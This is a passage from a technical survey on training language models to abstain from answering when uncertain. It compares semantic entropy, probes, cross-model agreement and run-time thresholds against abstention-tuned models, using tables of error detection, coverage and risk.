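The available measurements cover only parts of this question. In their control experiments, Asaria and colleagues measured overall error rates, not what happened to confident errors. In one test with 250 questions, they gave extra weight to answers on the questions where the model was least confident, and the error rate stayed about the same as before training. We can learn little about consistent errors from that test, because they occur where the model's confidence is high.

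In Yue and Vance's experiments, grading errors spread to new questions only when they were concentrated on one kind of question. Consistent errors could spread the same way if they come from a shared association, such as the one between surnames and birthplaces.

None of these experiments tracks the same consistent errors before and after abstention tuning. A direct test would measure the probability of each wrong answer before and after tuning, then count how many corrected examples it takes to change the answer. Comparing these errors with consistent errors left out of the training set would show how much of any change came from training on the errors themselves.

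### Using a second model's activations

A model's hidden states may contain signs of a consistent error even though its samples don't. Tan and colleagues compared several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they made one test set whose wrong answers were all consistent errors and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent errors. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two datasets.

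| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, new dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probes on two models, new dataset | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a consistent error. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, none can rank as more uncertain than a right answer, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. A few individual results are above 0.5, which is possible because a fresh set of samples can differ from the set used to identify the consistent errors.

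Token probability does not reliably identify consistent errors either, and its correlation with correctness can even reverse. Althoubi found that a higher probability for the final answer predicted correctness in Qwen3-8B without reasoning but predicted error with reasoning. When all sampled answers agree, Semantic Energy, which is computed from the model's logits, only modestly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

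The probes did much better because Tan and colleagues trained them on gold answers. In the two-model version, a second language model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe classifies its hidden state. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ comes from validation questions. If the probes give error scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the final score is 0.5. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the first probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

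The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes less compute than generating more samples. But the method needs access to both models' hidden states, and it needs gold answers to train both probes, so it loses the main advantage of agreement labels. *HACK* also found that probes caught more of the errors that models make with certainty than sampling did, and that including more of these errors in a probe's training data improved the probe further. Building that training data also requires knowing which answers are wrong.

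### Comparing answers with a second model

A developer can instead compare the two models' answers, which requires no gold answers or hidden states. Chejarla measured how often different checks repeated the default answer. Each cell below shows this first for wrong default answers, where repetition is harmful, then for right ones, where it is useful.

| Questions | Same model, temperature 0.8 | Same model, different prompt | Model from another family |
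|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72% / 95% | 54% / 91% | 44% / 90% |
| School science (ARC) | 77% / 98% | 49% / 97% | 41% / 97% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46% / 96% | 43% / 93% | 32% / 97% |
| TriviaQA | 46% / 91% | 37% / 86% | 22% / 83% |
| Natural Questions | 41% / 83% | 27% / 74% | 19% / 67% |

The other model repeated wrong answers least often on every dataset. But these figures cover all wrong default answers, and a second model is probably more likely to repeat a consistent error that comes from a common misconception than to repeat an unstable guess.

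Chejarla also tested rules that accept an answer only if all the checks agree.

| Answers that must agree | Coverage | Risk | Price per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples from one model | 72.5% | 7.9% | $0.35 |
| Ten samples from one model | 67.6% | 6.3% | $0.71 |
| Default answer, different prompt, another model | 70.1% | 5.4% | $0.21 |
| Two models with two prompts each | 66.2% | 4.2% | $0.28 |

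Three varied answers gave higher coverage and lower risk than ten samples from one model, at less than a third of the price, but they still let through 16% of all errors.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar comparison to an ordinary uncertainty score. It measures how much more similar a model's answers are to each other than to other models' answers. If the similarities were 0.95 and 0.50, the gap would be 0.45, a warning that the model consistently gives an answer that other models don't. In tests on ten long-answer tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding this gap improved decisions about when to abstain. The gap was most useful when a model's own answers agreed with each other.

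These methods work only if the models make different errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Other comparisons found far more overlap:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
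- In the financial study, Zhang and colleagues found 282 cases out of 4,264 that both models got wrong, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. In 159 cases, both were consistently wrong. Some overlap is natural, because hard questions are hard for both models.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

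Question format explains part of the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so two models can pick the same one by chance or because it looks plausible. In Chejarla's results, the second model repeated 41% to 44% of wrong answers on the multiple-choice tests but only 19% to 22% on the two sets of short-answer questions. A developer should therefore measure the overlap on the kind of question they intend to use, with models from different developers.

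Labelling a question "answer" only if a second model agrees would also increase over-abstention. In the invented example, suppose the second model repeats 40% of the 120 consistent errors and agrees with 85% of the 600 right answers. The questions labelled "answer" would then include 48 errors and 510 right answers. The risk would fall from 17% to 9%, but 90 questions that the first model could answer would be labelled "abstain".

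Chejarla found that a much weaker second model added little, which is a problem for a developer whose own model is already among the best. The tuned model also has to decide whether to answer without consulting the second model. If nothing in its internal state indicates that another model would disagree, training on the second model's disagreement cannot teach it to decline similar new questions.

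### Changing the prompt

Asking the same question in several ways requires only one model and should work best on errors that the prompt caused. In *HACK*, any two kinds of instruction shared only 29% to 47% of their combined errors, so a second prompt would often produce the right answer.

Errors with deeper causes persist when the question is reworded. In the financial study, 77.7% of the high-consistency errors had the same wrong answer in every variant. The figure was 69% for paraphrases and 100% for variants that only reordered the options. Ding found similar persistence when many students tested GPT-4.1 with prompts they had written themselves. On 28% of the graduate-level science questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, though only a few students tried each one.

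A different prompt can also make the model less accurate. Chejarla's alternative prompt for mathematics asked for the equations first, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.6% to 89.9%. Some problems that the model can solve with its usual prompt would then get an "abstain" label because the two prompts led to different answers.

### Looking up the answer

Retrieval gives a system documents from outside the model, which can show that a unanimous answer is false. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends this kind of grounding over polling more models. But retrieval won't catch consistent errors if the system searches only when confidence is low, an approach that Ni and colleagues mention as one use for confidence scores. Confidence is high on those errors, so the system would skip the search.

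To check the training labels, a developer would have to search for documents on every question whose sampled answers agree. In the example, that is at least 600 of the 1,000 questions if most right answers are stable. A judge would then compare each answer with the documents. This takes more work than sampling and works only where reliable documents exist. If the model learned a misconception from the web, a web search may return it too.

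### Spending a few gold answers

A developer can at least estimate the size of the problem with a small set of gold answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend this check before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. In the invented example, the developer could check 200 random questions from the 720 labelled "answer". The model would be wrong on about 33 of them, an estimated risk of 17% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

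Correcting every label takes many more gold answers. To find all 120 consistent errors, the developer would have to check all 720 questions, or 72% of the training set. Questions with scattered samples need gold answers less urgently, since most of them should be labeled "abstain" anyway. FiSCoRe's accuracy reward also requires gold answers to discourage repeated errors.

An option that requires less labeling is to train the model first on agreement among its sampled answers and then on a small set of gold answers, as Ni and colleagues did with 1,000 questions. So few examples cannot teach the model which individual facts it has wrong, but they can teach it that agreement is misleading on certain kinds of question, such as those that require combining several facts.

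This works only if consistent errors have something in common that the model can detect. They often seem to, since a probe that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's own hidden state reached an average AUROC of 0.75 on consistent errors from a new dataset. But Ni and colleagues did not report results for consistent errors separately. A developer who uses this method should test it on questions where the samples agree, because good average results could come entirely from questions where the samples disagree.

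## Is it better to train on these labels or to apply a threshold when answering?

Instead of training on a model's uncertainty scores, a developer can have a program outside the model compute the same score for each user's question and withhold the answer when the uncertainty is above a threshold. This leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can move the threshold at any time. Abstention tuning takes less compute once the model handles many questions, but it fixes how often the model answers. Tjandra and colleagues did not compare their tuned models with a run-time threshold on the same semantic entropy scores, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from models trained with gold answers.

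### Cost

Semantic-entropy tuning pays for sampling once. Labelling 2,000 training questions takes 22,000 generations, and the tuned model then needs one generation per query. A threshold on semantic entropy needs ten samples and a default answer for every query. After n queries, the total numbers of generations are:

- Tuning: 22,000 + n
- Threshold: 11n

The totals are equal after 2,200 queries, or 2,000 if the default answers to the training questions are not counted. The totals for clustering are also equal after about 2,000 queries, because each question needs the same number of entailment checks either way. Training increases the number of queries needed to reach equal totals, especially if the developer trains nine trial models to choose a threshold, as Tjandra and colleagues did. The count starts again whenever the developer replaces the model.

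At the prices Chejarla reported, ten short samples for each of a million queries would cost about $710, so the added delay may matter more than the money. The samples can run in parallel, but the user has to wait for the slowest one and then for the judge. With a reasoning model, ten chains of 4,000 tokens each would add 40,000 tokens to every query.

Tuning saves compute only in comparison with a threshold that needs samples for each query, which token probability and semantic entropy probes do not.

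### Accuracy at the same coverage

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with run-time thresholds at matched coverage. In their formula, introduced earlier, differences in risk come from wrong answers that training corrected (G_ans) and from the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong (G_dis). They trained each of three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on each of three sets of factual questions, giving nine combinations.

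The strongest models trained to abstain came from TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method compared earlier with semantic entropy. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. The published figures imply that the original model got about 39.8% of the questions wrong. The table breaks down the risk at 72.7% coverage, in percentage points.

| | Untrained model, semantic entropy threshold | TruthRL |
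|---|---|---|
| Original error rate divided by coverage | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Reduction from better answers | 0 | 6.1 |
| Reduction from withholding wrong answers | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| Risk | 22.1 | 16.2 |

TruthRL's lower risk comes entirely from better answers, in line with the averages over all nine combinations.

Scores that take less computation were worse at identifying wrong answers. On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 74.8% when the score came from asking the model whether its answer was true, and 59.5% for token probability. In the TriviaQA example, the figure for token probability was 43.8%, little better than the 39.8% expected from withholding answers at random. The models reasoned step by step before answering, which may have made the final answer probable whether or not it was right.

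These results also favour training in one respect, because TruthRL was about as good as semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline but used one generation per query instead of eleven.

### Training for accuracy first

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train a model only to answer well and use a threshold to decide when it should abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The developer first trains the model with reinforcement learning, which gives right answers a reward of 1 and everything else −1, then uses a separate score to decide which answers to withhold. Of the scores they tested, the one from an accuracy probe that reads the end of the response worked best on average.

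They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method designed to keep models from becoming overconfident or abstaining too much. Each row of the table takes the coverage of one abstention-trained method and gives the average risk at that coverage. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Method that sets the coverage | That method | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
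|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With the probe, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points below TruthRL, 8.1 below R-Tuning and 9.4 below UCPO. Its lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

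Even without accuracy training, a semantic entropy threshold had a lower average risk than R-Tuning or UCPO. R-Tuning may have done poorly partly because it uses gold answers as training targets.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. At R-Tuning's coverage on TriviaQA, this model's risk with a semantic entropy threshold rose from 7.1% before accuracy training to 9.7% after, even though the model became more accurate overall. With a new probe trained on the updated model, risk fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. Developers who plan to use agreement labels after accuracy training should therefore check that disagreement still predicts errors.

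### What this suggests about agreement labels

The comparison is only indirect evidence about agreement labels, because Zhang and colleagues did not tune any model on them. All three methods that train models to abstain used gold answers, as did the accuracy training and the probe in TAPS.

Their formula gives a rough prediction for a direct test. Semantic-entropy tuning trains a model on its own answers, so it should correct few errors, and G_ans should be close to zero. To beat a threshold on the same scores, the tuned model would therefore have to be better at choosing which questions to decline. But it has to choose without drawing samples, much as a semantic entropy probe does, and those probes usually detect errors somewhat less well than sampling. The tuned model would probably have slightly higher risk than the threshold at the same coverage, but use far less computation per query.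 Tuning could still achieve lower risk if learning from many questions smooths out chance errors in the individual scores.

### Changing how often the model answers

A medical service and a trivia game could use the same model and apply different thresholds when answering. With abstention tuning, a developer has to train a separate model for each answer rate. If the tuning uses semantic entropy, the developer can reuse the scores to make labels for a new threshold, but still has to train again.

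Changing the reward in reinforcement learning gives surprisingly little control over how often a model abstains. When Zhang and colleagues gave abstaining the same reward as a wrong answer (−1), Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases changed it little. For Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.5, when it should have fallen. Che and colleagues attribute such collapses in coverage to the training process. As a model answers less often, both the reward and the penalty for departing from its original behaviour lose their influence, so little pushes it back towards answering.

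Separate training runs can produce a wider range of abstention rates. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, with wrong-answer penalties ranging from 0 to 10. Abstention rose from near zero to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems. However, a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 declined to answer anything.

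It would be more convenient to train one model and state the required confidence or the penalty in the prompt, but the results so far are poor:

- Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties, and its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points.
- Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B at several confidence thresholds. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered its coverage on TriviaQA by about 2 points.
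- Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training at four thresholds put the coverage in the right order.

Moon also found that the trained abstention depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained at two thresholds answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93%. An external threshold would still withhold low-scoring answers after this change, although the new prompt could affect the scores.

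Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that a model trained with thresholds in the prompt largely ignored them. They then trained it to state a confidence p with each answer and applied the threshold afterwards. One version of the reward was

R = 2pv − p²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 1.4p − p², which is highest at p = 0.7. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and the developer can still choose any threshold. This reward needs verified answers, but the models that Ni and colleagues trained to state their agreement could be used with a movable threshold in the same way.

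### New kinds of question

An adjustable threshold still has to be set correctly. Moon asked models whether their answers were true and used gold answers to convert the resulting scores into probabilities of being right. With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. With a conversion fitted on PopQA, the models answered cautiously on TriviaQA and did not score worse than if they had declined every question.

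Terven and colleagues had a similar problem with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judges each answer. Compared with a threshold on the original model's own judgment, the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on Natural Questions, 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, so it did worse than always abstaining under their scoring rule. The models they trained with reinforcement learning to abstain also scored below always abstaining on that dataset. If a threshold fails on new questions, the developer can reset it with a small set of gold answers, whereas a tuned model needs new training.

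A judgment trained into a model's weights may also transfer less well than a score read from its hidden state. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task, judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The score uses a fixed direction, which is the average hidden state for passages that contain the answer minus the average for passages that don't. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments by Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets.

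| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Judgment trained into the weights with LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The trained judgment was best on familiar data but worst on new data. However, the comparison favours the fixed direction, because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold for each new dataset and left the trained model unchanged. They set each threshold at the median score, which works well here because exactly half the questions were unanswerable.

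The full system, YOPO, answers and decides whether to abstain in a single pass through a frozen model. A small added network edits the hidden states to improve the answer. These edits also disturb the abstention score, so a second network estimates what the hidden state would have been without them, and the system computes the score from that estimate. In tests on four question-answering datasets, YOPO beat the frozen model in 31 of 36 settings and usually came close to a version that used two passes. But YOPO detects missing information in a passage, not gaps in the model's knowledge, so it can't directly replace semantic entropy for questions asked without a passage.

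### Reasons to train abstention into the model

Asaria and colleagues give two reasons for training: the finished model needs no external scorer, and abstention can interact with how the model writes its answer. Not needing a scorer helps when a developer releases a model for others to run, since those users may not install a separate scoring program. It also helps on a phone or laptop, where generating ten extra samples per question could be too slow.

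The choice between training and a threshold matters most for long answers. A threshold on a whole biography can only show or withhold all of it, and scoring each claim by sampling would take hundreds of extra generations. Wu and colleagues also note that replacing one step of a mathematical solution with "I don't know" makes the rest incoherent, so their system keeps the full solution and highlights the uncertain steps. A trained model can instead leave out only what it doesn't know, for example by giving a person's profession and saying that it doesn't know the birth date. There is little evidence that training on agreement labels produces this behaviour, and Tjandra and colleagues left paragraphs and biographies to future work.

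Training may also give better results when wrong answers are penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for a particular penalty scored higher than models that used a threshold on stated confidence whenever there was a penalty. They did not test a threshold on semantic entropy, and they trained their models with verified answers.

A developer can also apply a threshold to a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a probe to TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B. On two of the three datasets, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. But the threshold could only make the model more cautious, because the model had produced no answer to the questions it declined. A developer who combines the two should therefore train the model to decline only questions no user would want it to guess at, and use the threshold for the rest.
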